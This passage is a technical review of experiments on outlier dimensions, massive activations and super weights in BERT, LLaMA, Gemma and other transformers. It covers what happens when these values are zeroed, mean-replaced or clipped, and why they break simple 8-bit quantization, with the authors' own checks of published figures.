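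Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled the two outliers in BERT-base before fine-tuning, then trained the model on each GLUE task. Scores fell by only about 1.5 points on average, compared with about 22 when both outliers were disabled after fine-tuning. The largest drop was 2.9 points, on CoLA. (The paper's text gives an average of 1.1, but the values in its table average about 1.5.) A few epochs of training were enough for the model to recover most of the lost performance. It may have shifted the outliers' role to other dimensions or, if the zeroed weights were free to change, begun to rebuild the outliers.

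Kovaleva and others had found in earlier work that even a BERT with random weights and no pre-training can learn the GLUE tasks fairly well. Good scores after fine-tuning therefore do not prove that the damaged model regained everything it had learned before, and the experiment did not measure whether it could predict hidden words as well as the original. Still, the recovery makes it unlikely that these two coordinates hold knowledge that exists nowhere else in the network. More likely, the other weights had adapted to large values at these positions and could adapt to their absence.

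The dependence builds up during pre-training. Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium model from scratch and saw the scales and biases of individual dimensions begin to diverge after about 50,000 steps, around the time the loss started to fall. Puccetti and colleagues caution that the warm-up phase, in which the learning rate rises to its full value, also ended around then, so the timing proves little. They followed a BERT-base through 2 million steps and fine-tuned each saved version on MNLI with and without its outliers. Removing dimension 218, alone or together with 674, began to lower accuracy after about 80,000 steps. For most of the first million steps, the intact model kept improving while the version without its outliers got worse. Later, the version without outliers slowly regained some accuracy, with large swings between neighbouring checkpoints. Removing 674 alone did not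 have the same effect, which suggests that the two dimensions became important separately.

*DINOv3* reports almost the reverse of the BERT result. The trained vision model still worked without its large dimensions, but performance dropped when the developers added a penalty during training to keep these dimensions small. DINOv3 seems to have needed them, or something else the penalty suppressed, only during training, whereas BERT depends on its outliers after training, though it can recover from their removal with a little more training.

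## Zeroing massive activations or fixing them at their average

Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B either to zero or to their mean, and the two interventions gave opposite results. Later researchers repeated both interventions on other models and traced the massive activations back to individual weights.

### Both interventions in LLaMA2

Sun and colleagues overwrote at most four numbers per text in the 7B model and two in the 13B model, all at a single layer. They set each number either to zero or to its average over 100 text sequences. They then measured perplexity on encyclopedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five question-answering tests with no worked examples in the prompt.

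| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
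| LLaMA2-13B | set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tests have two answer choices and the other two have four, so random guessing would score about 40% on average. Both models do no better than that when their massive activations are set to zero. The infinite perplexities are probably due to numerical overflow. Owen and colleagues repeated the intervention on LLaMA2-7B and measured a perplexity of 8,115 on WikiText, at which the model is still useless.

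As a control, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen entries of near-median size did not lower performance. Replacing the massive activations with their means also had practically no effect, so these models' performance depends on having large values at these positions but not on how those values vary from text to text. Sun and colleagues therefore compare massive activations to the bias $b$ in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, a learned constant that the layer adds regardless of its input.

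They tested only these two replacement values, so the experiment does not show how far a massive activation could be moved from its average before performance suffers. The arithmetic of normalization suggests that it could be moved a long way.

### How one large value controls the whole token

As in the earlier RMSNorm example, zeroing one dominant entry enlarges all the other normalized coordinates of its token. Suppose a token has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 2,500 and the others equal to 0.5, and all learned scales are 1. Zeroing the large entry then makes each of the others 78 times as large after normalization. Intermediate values behave quite differently from zero:

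| Large entry before normalization | The same entry after | Each other entry after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 64.0 | 0.013 |
| 1,250 | 64.0 | 0.026 |
| 250 | 63.5 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Halving the large entry hardly affects the next block, because the entry's normalized value cannot exceed $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ and is already close to that limit when the entry is a tenth of its original size. In LLaMA2-7B the largest massive activation has a standard deviation of about 5.5% of its mean, and normalization removes almost all of that variation before it reaches any block. Mean replacement would therefore be nearly harmless for any single entry this dominant, whatever caused its fluctuations. This supports describing massive activations as constants, but it also means that the result is due as much to the architecture as to what the model has learned.

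In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occupy two coordinates, with averages of about 2,557 and −1,507. Normalization preserves the ratio between them, so a change to only one would still reach the next block. Sun and colleagues found that the normalized vectors of tokens with massive activations were nearly identical, with two prominent entries and almost nothing else, even though the words were different.

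Predictions at thousands of other positions fail too, because later layers direct much of their attention to these few tokens. Normalization treats each token separately, so it can't spread the damage between positions.

The same pattern occurs in some vision models. In CLIP ViT-L, an image encoder, zeroing the two largest massive activations significantly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, while fixing them at their average reduced it negligibly. Sun and colleagues ran a stricter test on DINOv2 models with registers, which are extra learned tokens processed alongside the image patches. In the largest of these models, massive activations occur only in one register. They replaced the entire vector of every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points across the four model sizes tested,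 so the registers behave as constants in every coordinate and at every layer.

### Seventeen models with different results

Owen and colleagues applied both interventions to a wider range of language models. They found massive activations in 17 of 18 models when the input began with the start-of-sequence token, a special marker normally placed before the first word in many models' input. OLMo-2-7B had none. The table gives perplexity on WikiText with and without this marker, ordered by how much damage zeroing did.

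| Model | Intact | Zero | Average | Intact, no marker | Zero, no marker | Average, no marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 | 3.1 × 10⁸ | none found | none found |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 | 5.00 | 1.8 million | 4.98 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 | 7.28 | 22,145 | 7.29 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 | 7.10 | 9,014 | 7.10 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 | 5.12 | 8,115 | 5.12 |
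| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 | 9.07 | 7,365 | 9.09 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 6.90 | 8.47 | 266.79 | 9.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 | 57.14 | none found | none found |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 | 10.88 | 117.27 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 | 122.60 | none found | none found |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 5.29 | 4.87 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 9.79 | 11.67 | 11.72 | 11.65 |
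| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 | 6.06 | 6.18 | 6.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 14.35 | 15.87 | 14.91 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 | 30.22 | 30.21 | 30.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.97 | 10.98 | 10.97 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 64.40 | 62.13 | 62.26 | 61.94 |

With the marker in place, zeroing destroys the performance of six models. It multiplies perplexity by 10 to 25 in another three and raises it by at most 11% in the remaining eight. Collapses like LLaMA2's are therefore common but far from universal.

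In the published results for mean replacement, some Gemma-3 values seem to be in the wrong columns. The PG-19 perplexity of Gemma-3-1B is printed as 6.90, although the intact model has 16.56, and the three values for Gemma-3-4B are printed as 11.79, 11.81 and 15.92. If 15.92 belongs to the 1B model and the other three values each move one column to the right, all four are close to the intact models' values. The table above assumes this arrangement. As printed, the values would imply that mean replacement raises the WikiText perplexity of Gemma-3-4B by 71%. The values for Gemma-3-12B look correct.

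Phi-2's perplexity was 64 before any intervention, about twice that of GPT-2, a much weaker model. Owen and colleagues tested Phi-2 on sequences of 4,096 tokens, twice the length it was built for, so its results are poor evidence of how it works under normal conditions.

WikiText also understates the damage in some models. Zeroing raises the perplexity of Falcon-2-11B by about 8% on WikiText but by about 20% on the books of PG-19, and the figures are similar without the marker. Owen and colleagues count this model among those that do not need their massive activations, but the damage is small only compared with a total collapse.

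No simple property of a model predicts how much zeroing harms it. Zeroing is nearly harmless in Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B but raises perplexity 25-fold in Gemma-3-4B, so size does not predict the harm. Owen and colleagues also compared models with and without gated feed-forward blocks, in which one projection controls how much of another passes through. Zeroing does almost no harm to four of the five models without gating, but the same is true of four of the twelve gated models that have massive activations. The researchers noticed a weak pattern in which zeroing tends to do more harm if the massive activations rise quickly in the first layers, stay flat through the middle, and fall quickly at the end. Gemma-7B is an exception, since its largest values spike in the last layer and zeroing still ruins it.

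This pattern may partly reflect where the researchers intervened. They zeroed the values once, in the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA-2-7B, a single layer writes nearly the whole value, so the edit removes it for the rest of the network. In Phi-2 and OPT the values build up over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they grow in several steps, so an early edit deletes only the first part and later layers may add the rest. Even a fraction of the usual value can dominate its token after normalization, as the worked example shows. Zeroing may therefore be harmless because the model restored the value. Showing that a model can do without the value would require repeating the edit in every layer. Restoration does not fully explain the pattern, however, because the massive activations of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-4B also keep growing with depth, and zeroing harms both models badly.

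### The start-of-sequence token

Sun and colleagues left out the start-of-sequence token by default. When they added it, the massive activations stayed in the same places in the two LLaMA2 models, but some moved to the added token in Mixtral-8x7B. Owen and colleagues ran every test with and without the token because models normally receive it in use.

Without the token, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have no massive activations and predict text badly even before anyone edits them. The perplexity of Gemma-2-9B, for example, rises from 6.38 to 122.60. An analyst who forgets the token could wrongly conclude that these models never have massive activations, when its absence has left them barely functioning. Omitting the token hardly affects LLaMA, Mistral, OLMo and Falcon, and their first ordinary token takes over its role.

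In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the token's massive activations raises perplexity by 11%, while leaving out the token multiplies it by 19. Either later layers restore the values after the edit, or the model also relies on other properties of the token.

The marker also affects what mean replacement can show. In a GPT-style model, the first token can draw only on itself. If it is always the same marker, its hidden state in each layer is the same for every text, so replacing its activations with their averages changes nothing. Many of the perfect matches in the left half of the table are therefore guaranteed. With the marker, only massive activations at later tokens test the idea that these activations are constant.

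The runs without the marker and the original experiment by Sun and colleagues are more informative, because their first token is an ordinary word that differs between texts. Mean replacement still does very little in most models. The clearest exceptions are Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, where it raises perplexity on WikiText by about 6% and 4%, and on web text by about 7% in both. In these two models, and in Falcon-7B, Owen and colleagues found massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" as well as at the start and at punctuation. They used one average for the first token and another for all later tokens, and a single average fits a mixed group of words less well. The small increases in perplexity may come from this coarse averaging, or the two models may use some of the variation that averaging removes.

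### Single weights that write the large values

If a model depends on a few large entries, it should also depend on the weights that produce them. In Llama-style models, the feed-forward block first expands each normalized hidden state into a longer intermediate vector, and a matrix called the down-projection then maps this vector back to the size of the hidden state. With $X_{im}$ for entry $m$ of the intermediate vector at token $i$, and $W_{jm}$ for the weight that connects it to output coordinate $j$, the output is

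$$Y_{ij} = \sum_m X_{im}\,W_{jm}.$$

Many terms normally contribute to this sum, but at a massive activation a single product can account for nearly all of it, so that $Y_{ij} \approx X_{im}W_{jm}$ (Graphcore Research's *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a summary of the original work). Setting $W_{jm}$ to zero therefore prevents the massive activation.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, reported that deleting a single weight of this kind, which they call a super weight, can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. To find it, one runs the model once on any text and looks for a layer where the input and output of the down-projection both contain an extreme value. The weight's row $j$ is the position of the extreme output, and its column $m$ is the position of the extreme input.

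In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) traced the cause one step further back, to the intermediate vector of an early feed-forward block. They call the weights that produce the largest entries of this vector "massive weights", so a massive weight makes $X_{im}$ large, and a super weight passes it on to the hidden state. The massive weights lie in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B and layer 4 of Llama-2-13B, the same layers where Sun and colleagues independently saw massive activations appear. Their five leading positions are the same in the base and chat versions of both models, so fine-tuning for conversation did not change them.

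For Mistral-7B, the largest intermediate entry is number 7310 in layer 2, and Sun and colleagues found massive activations in dimension 2070 of the hidden state. The weight in row 2070 and column 7310 is therefore the obvious candidate for a super weight. The related model Mixtral-8x7B has the same two indices. It divides each feed-forward block into eight parallel "experts" and sends each token through only some of them. Its massive weights all lie in expert 4 of layer 2. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that other open mixture-of-experts models also have a very small set of experts that play a pivotal role.

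*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the deletion in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues published. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, most with four answer choices.

| Model | Weights set to zero | WikiText perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 to 47,951 | 60.6% to 27.0% |
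| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 to 42,024 | 73.3% to 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 to 3,543 | 81.9% to 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 to infinite | 80.3% to 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 to infinite | 80.8% to 25.1% |

Multiple-choice scores alone can understate damage, as OLMo-7B shows. Its perplexity rises more than 4,000-fold, yet it still answers 60.5% of the questions correctly. The test only compares the probabilities the model assigns to a few fixed answers, and a model that can no longer write a sentence may still rank those answers fairly well.

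In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest-magnitude weights. Perplexity and accuracy hardly changed, and they conclude that the effect of deleting super weights does not apply to all language models. The experiment does not support that conclusion, because they changed how they selected the weights as well as which models they tested. It does show that a large weight need not be a super weight. A large product $X_{im}W_{jm}$ also requires a large intermediate entry $X_{im}$, which ranking the weights alone cannot reveal. Two of the five unaffected models are Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, in which Owen and colleagues raised perplexity into the thousands by zeroing massive activations. Some weights in these models must produce those activations, and the ranking by magnitude evidently missed them.

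To check whether super weights depend on the input, Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 WikiText passages and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in each. The same nine weights appeared in every passage, and the next most frequent appeared in 63% of them. This fits the idea of a constant, which has to be present in every text. However, the deletion experiment zeroed only two weights, so it remains open whether the model needs all nine.

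They also trained some of these weights while keeping the rest of OLMo-1B fixed. Training between 100 and 8,192 selected weights reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy from 61% to about 25%, which is what guessing would give. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64%. Changing the selected weights alone should be harmful if they set constants to which the rest of the network has adapted. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the random control is a single run and the paper describes the selected weights both as the largest by magnitude and as the positions found by Yu and colleagues, who identified only two in this model.

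### Masking the first token's input to attention

Setting a massive activation to zero in the hidden state removes it from every later computation. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried narrower edits in Qwen3-4B, where massive activations appear at the first token in layer 7 and come mainly from that layer's feed-forward block. When they removed this block, large values still arose in the middle layers but then faded. The massive activation persisted at a much smaller size when they removed only the normalization before the block.

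Shi and colleagues change the first token's input to attention without changing its hidden state. In each layer after the massive activation has formed, they zero a chosen fraction of the input's coordinates, taking those with the largest learned RMSNorm scales. They hoped to make the first token less rigid, since its input to attention is almost the same for every text. They applied this mask to a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without further training and averaged its accuracy over five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

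| Share of coordinates masked | 0 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 64.43% | 64.91% | 64.88% | 64.74% | 64.63% | 37.89% |

The gain is half a percentage point at most. The largest improvement on a single test at the 10% setting is on ARC-Challenge, from 86.69% to 87.54%, or ten more correct answers out of 1,172. A score on a test of that length has a sampling error of about one percentage point. Shi and colleagues report standard deviations of zero for many of these scores, but those come from repeated runs on the same questions, so they don't show how well the result would carry over to new ones. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, but the paper does not include one.

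Results from other models give little support for a general improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, applying the same mask without further training lowered all five test scores by 0.07 to 0.8 points. In Qwen3-8B, it raised three scores, lowered one and left one unchanged. It is safer to conclude that attention can work without most of the first token's coordinates than that removing them improves it.

The controls are more informative than the gains. Shi and colleagues compared their mask with one that removes the coordinates with the largest activations and one that removes random coordinates:

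| Mask on the first token | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30% | 86.69% | 64.15% |
| Largest RMSNorm scales | 81.03% | 87.54% | 64.63% |
| Random coordinates | 56.02% | 57.52% | 53.67% |
| Largest activations | 49.24% | 29.10% | 51.14% |
| All coordinates | 49.44% | 29.66% | 61.75% |

(The paper's own comparison gives 65.15% for the unmasked model on StrategyQA, which would make the proposed mask harmful there. Two other tables in the paper give 64.15%, so the higher figure is probably a misprint. For the proposed mask, the researchers also chose whichever share of coordinates scored best on each test, which favours it slightly.)

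Removing the largest activations ruins the model, but removing the coordinates with the largest scales does not, even when the mask covers 70% of the vector. The second mask must therefore mostly miss the massive activations, so their coordinates must have some of the smallest scales. On two of the three tests, masking only the largest activations does as much damage as masking the whole vector. The normalization example predicts this result. When a token has a massive activation, its other coordinates are close to zero after normalization, so removing them has little effect on attention. A random mask may cause so much damage because it can hit a massive coordinate in some layers.

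Shi and colleagues interpret the collapse under a full mask as evidence that a model needs its attention sink, the token that receives much attention whatever its meaning, and that weakening the sink is better than removing it. The full mask does not test this cleanly because it makes two changes, either of which could have caused the collapse. It sets the first token's key vector to zero, so the token scores zero with every query. Softmax still gives some attention to a token with a score of zero, and a large share if the other scores are negative. The mask also deletes the information that other tokens would have received from the first one.

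The effect also depends on how many layers the mask covers. For tests of mathematics and safety, Shi and colleagues masked only the first layer in which the massive activation appears. With a full mask there, accuracy on GSM8K was about 21%, compared with 20% for the unmasked model, and accuracy on a harder set of mathematics problems fell from 43.0% to 38.3%. The score on XSTest, which checks whether a model needlessly refuses harmless requests, rose from 66% to 80%.

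Training with the mask in place removes most of the model's dependence on the masked values. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with every coordinate of the first token masked in all the later layers. Its mean accuracy on the five tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.2%, about two points below the model fine-tuned without the mask and 24 points above the model masked only after training. BERT recovered similarly when it was fine-tuned after its outlier dimensions were removed.

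## Why outliers broke simple 8-bit quantization

Zeroing an outlier directly changes only that value. Simple 8-bit quantization stores the outliers nearly exactly but loses much of the detail in the ordinary values. Its failure in large models is therefore weaker evidence that a model needs its outliers than the effects of zeroing them.

### Absmax and zeropoint arithmetic

An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, and absmax quantization uses the 255 from −127 to 127. It divides every number in a group by a step $s$ and rounds to the nearest integer. Multiplying by $s$ again gives the approximate value:

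$$s = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{127}, \qquad q_i = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x_i}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{x}_i = s\,q_i .$$

The largest value in the group sets the step size for the whole group. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Dettmers and colleagues examined, a typical outlier had a magnitude of about 60. If the largest value is 60, the step is 60/127, or about 0.47, and every value below 0.24 in magnitude rounds to zero. If the largest value is 3, the step is only about 0.024.

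| Original value | Stored value if the largest is 60 | Stored value if the largest is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | – |
| 3 | 2.83 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |

With a step of 0.47, the ordinary dimensions in these models, which usually range from −3.5 to 3.5, get only 15 levels, one fewer than a 4-bit integer offers. Rounding changes the outliers very little relative to their size.

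Zeropoint quantization fits the levels to the actual range of the values, which need not be symmetric around zero. Its step is

$$s = \frac{\max_i x_i - \min_i x_i}{254},$$

and it shifts the integers so that they cover the range from the smallest value to the largest. Dettmers and colleagues found that almost every outlier dimension is either always positive or always negative, which suits this method. If the values run from −60 to 3, absmax still reserves levels for numbers up to +60 and never uses 121 of them. Zeropoint uses them all, and its step is 0.25 instead of 0.47. The gain can never exceed a factor of two, or one extra bit, and it disappears if the group contains large values of both signs. The shift also adds extra terms to every matrix product, which slows the calculation on hardware that has no special instruction for it, so absmax is more common.

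### Why a separate scale for each token was not enough

The obvious remedy is to quantize in smaller groups, so that an outlier spoils only its own group. The matrix product limits which groups are practical. Let $X$ hold one token's vector in each row and let $W$ be a weight matrix. Each entry of $Y = XW$ is a sum over the hidden coordinates $j$:

$$Y_{tk} = \sum_j X_{tj}W_{jk}.$$

Suppose each token $t$ has its own step $s_t$ and each output column $k$ of the weights has its own step $r_k$. With $q_{tj}$ and $p_{jk}$ for the rounded integers, both steps come out of the sum:

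$$Y_{tk} \approx s_t\,r_k \sum_j q_{tj}\,p_{jk}.$$

The processor can add up thousands of integer products and multiply by $s_t r_k$ once at the end. If each hidden coordinate has its own step $a_j$ instead, that step stays inside:

$$Y_{tk} \approx r_k \sum_j a_j\,q_{tj}\,p_{jk}.$$

If each activation coordinate has its own scale, the processor must rescale each product before adding it, which loses much of the benefit of integer arithmetic. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) make this argument for BERT in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*. In *MUXQ*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) give the same reason why most methods use one activation scale per token or one for the whole matrix, although a scale per coordinate would be more accurate.

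Outlier dimensions are the worst case for this restriction because they occupy a few fixed columns of $X$ and are large in most rows. Nearly every token therefore contains a value that makes its quantization step too large for its ordinary values. If three tokens have values of 55, 60 and 65 in the outlier coordinate, their steps are 0.43, 0.47 and 0.51, and an ordinary value of 0.2 rounds to zero in all three. A massive activation at the first token would be much less of a problem, because with a separate scale for each token it would affect only the first token's step.

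### Perplexity from 125 million to 13 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues compared these schemes in five models of different sizes, measuring perplexity on web text. In the table, "per token" means one activation scale for each token. "Per token and column" adds one weight scale for each output column, a combination they call vector-wise quantization.

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
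|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Absmax, per token | 30.93 | 17.08 | 15.24 | 14.13 | 16.49 |
| Absmax, per token and column | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Zeropoint, one scale per matrix | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| Zeropoint, per token and column | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |

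Plain absmax quantization raises perplexity by about 5% at 2.7 billion parameters and by 53% at 13 billion. The quantized 13-billion-parameter model is worse than the quantized 1.3-billion-parameter one. Zeropoint quantization reduces the increase at 13 billion to 12%. Using separate weight scales makes almost no difference at that size (perplexity is 16.49 without them and 16.48 with them), which suggests that the activations cause the degradation.

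Results for the smallest model support the argument about token scales. Plain absmax more than triples its perplexity, the largest relative increase in the table, but giving each token its own scale removes about 85% of the increase in log perplexity. At 13 billion parameters, the same change removes only about a third. Outlier features appear at 22% of token positions in Meta's 125-million-parameter model and 73% in its 13-billion-parameter model, so most tokens in the small model have no outlier to distort their scale.

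Dettmers and colleagues report that the failure begins near 6.7 billion parameters, where the share of affected layers jumps from 65% to 100% and the share of affected token positions from 35% to 75%. When they plot these shares against perplexity instead of parameter count, the rise is smooth, so the shares seem to follow how well a model predicts text more closely than they follow its size.

Much smaller models can fail too. Lee and colleagues applied absmax with one scale per matrix to three sizes of GPT-2 and measured perplexity on WikiText-2. The damage was smaller in larger models. Perplexity rose from 25.2 to 50.6 in the smallest, from 18.5 to 22.5 in the medium one, and from 16.5 to 17.1 in the large one. Outlier dimensions may not be the whole cause, because the one outlier feature that Dettmers and colleagues found in the smallest GPT-2 has typical values of only −8 to −6. Lee and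 colleagues also quantized the input of the second feed-forward layer, which can contain large values of its own and which Dettmers and colleagues left out of their search for outliers.

Lee and colleagues' tests at lower precision confirm that activations are harder to round than weights. In the smallest GPT-2, perplexity stayed at 25.4 with 8-bit weights and activations and a separate scale for each vector. Reducing the weights to 5 bits raised it to 27.5, while reducing the activations to 5 bits raised it to 152. The tests simulated quantization by rounding the numbers but multiplying them in floating point, so the results measure accuracy, not speed.

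### The earlier failure in BERT

Bondarenko and colleagues had found the problem in BERT-base a year before the work on large language models. They fine-tuned the model for eight GLUE tasks and then quantized it without further training. Quantizing both weights and activations to 8 bits lowered the average score from 83.06 to 71.03. Quantizing only the activations lowered it to 70.25, but quantizing only the weights did not lower it (83.23).

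To find which activations caused the damage, they quantized all activations, kept the weights at full precision, and then exempted one type of activation at a time. They used a simple range estimate for this test, so the starting scores are lower than in the main experiment.

| Activations exempt from quantization | STS-B | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.64 | 42.67 | 50.74 |
| Sum of the initial embeddings | 67.57 | 46.82 | 51.22 |
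| Attention scores before softmax | 70.92 | 42.54 | 51.84 |
| Attention weights after softmax | 72.83 | 50.35 | 50.23 |
| Output of self-attention | 70.47 | 46.57 | 50.98 |
| Hidden state plus feed-forward output | 81.57 | 82.56 | 89.73 |
| All (the original model) | 89.09 | 84.91 | 91.58 |

The only exemption from quantization that restores most of the accuracy on all three tasks is the one for the sum that BERT computes after each feed-forward block, before LayerNorm. Exempting this sum in just layers 10 and 11 raises the MNLI score to 81.24 and the STS-B score to 79.40.

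Simple 8-bit quantization fails because the output of the feed-forward block in layer 11 contains strong outliers, while its input has a far narrower range. When the two are added, an 8-bit scale wide enough to cover the outliers is too coarse for the other values. The outliers again lie in a few fixed dimensions, and they tend to occur with the separator token that BERT places after each sentence. Bondarenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in all layers of BERT-base, as well as in BERT-large, RoBERTa and two smaller models.

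*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) repeated the experiment on QNLI with one fine-tuned BERT-base, and accuracy fell from 89.66% to 54.33%. In measurements on 64 examples, the largest 1% of channels (seven or eight coordinates) accounted for 15% of the sum of squared activations at the embeddings and 55% in layer 11, which helps explain why the late layers are the most fragile.

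### What rounding failure reveals about importance

The failure shows that the activations have a wide range and that the model needs the ordinary values that rounding erases, but not that it needs the outliers. If every weight multiplying an outlier coordinate were zero, the coordinate would contribute nothing to the product. Absmax would still use that coordinate to set the step size, and would round the useful values to zero.

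A comparison of GLUE scores suggests that 8-bit quantization and zeroing outlier dimensions damage BERT differently. The table shows how the score on each task changed when Bondarenko and colleagues quantized weights and activations to 8 bits, and when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed outlier dimensions 308 and 381.

| Task | 8-bit quantization | Outliers set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | −39.3 | −12.2 |
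| MNLI | −34.6 | −27.9 |
| STS-B | −8.1 | −44.1 |
| QQP | −5.9 | −13.0 |
| RTE | −5.4 | −10.0 |
| CoLA | −2.5 | −32.3 |
| SST-2 | −0.6 | −20.8 |
| MRPC | +0.2 | −8.6 |

Removing the outliers cuts the CoLA score by more than half, but 8-bit rounding hardly lowers it. QNLI shows the reverse. The two groups fine-tuned their own models, and Bondarenko and colleagues chose the best range settings for each task, so small differences mean little, but differences of 20 or 30 points are harder to dismiss. If quantization hurt BERT mainly by corrupting its outliers, the tasks that depend most on the outliers should have lost the most.

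The outliers also don't seem to need more than 8 bits. When Bondarenko and colleagues gave every coordinate its own 8-bit scale, an impractical scheme, QNLI accuracy returned to 90.66%. The outliers were still 8-bit numbers, and only the ordinary values had gained much precision. This is evidence against the claim by Dettmers and colleagues that even tiny errors in the outliers greatly harm the model, at least for BERT on this task.

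### Clipping the outliers

An experimenter can damage the outliers directly by clipping them, which means replacing every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Clipping is a standard step in quantization. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) describes it as accepting a large error on a few values in return for smaller rounding errors on most values. A common rule sets the limit at a percentile of the absolute values. According to *A Comprehensive Study on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), the percentile is usually 99.99% or 99.999%, and lower percentiles cut off too many large values.

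With outliers as large as those in transformers, clipping produces far more squared error than rounding does. In a vector of 768 entries, suppose one equals 60 and the rest lie within ±3. Keeping the full range gives each ordinary value an error of at most 0.24, so their squared errors add up to at most 43. Clipping the large entry to 3 produces a squared error of 57², or 3,249. An algorithm that minimizes squared error will therefore keep the outlier accurate and round the ordinary values coarsely, even if the outlier is of no use to the model. Because squared error measures only size, the clipping limit that such an algorithm chooses does not show whether the outlier is important.

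Kaliaperumal tested clipping values at percentile limits on BERT-base and QNLI. With limits at 99%, 99.5%, 99.9% and 99.99%, accuracy stayed at about 50.54%, below the 54.33% of plain 8-bit quantization. Kaliaperumal concludes that the dominant channels carry meaningful information, but the experiment cannot establish this because it clips and rounds at the same time. Two coordinates make up 0.26% of the values in BERT-base. If they contain all the largest values, a limit at 99% cuts both down to ordinary size, so accuracy could fall because of the clipping. A limit at 99.99% clips only about 4% of their entries and leaves the quantization step nearly as coarse as before, so accuracy could fall because of the rounding.

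The scores also suggest that the model had stopped distinguishing between inputs. QNLI has two possible answers, and another of Kaliaperumal's quantized models scored 49.46%, which adds up to exactly 100% with the 50.54% score. This would happen if one model always gave the first answer and the other always gave the second. Once a model has collapsed this far, further damage doesn't change its accuracy. The results also come from a single task and a single random seed.

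A cleaner test clips the large values and leaves everything else at full precision. In *OliVe*, Guo, Leng and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT-base on GLUE. They limited every value to three standard deviations of its tensor (the array of numbers it belongs to) and called the resulting loss of accuracy "unacceptable". Setting the same number of randomly chosen ordinary values to zero had almost no effect. Because the experiment involved no rounding, it is evidence that the model needs some of its large values to be large.

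The evidence is less specific than it first appears. Guo and colleagues report clipping about 1% of the values, but their counts for BERT-base imply about 0.46%. They paired neighbouring values and found one outlier in 0.84% of the pairs and two in 0.04%. Even a normal distribution has 0.27% of its values beyond three standard deviations, so many of the clipped values may have been the upper end of the ordinary range. The test also covered tensors throughout the model, not only the hidden state. Finally, clipping a value of 60 to a small fraction of its size changes it much more than zeroing changes an ordinary value. The same mismatch weakens the random controls in zeroing experiments.

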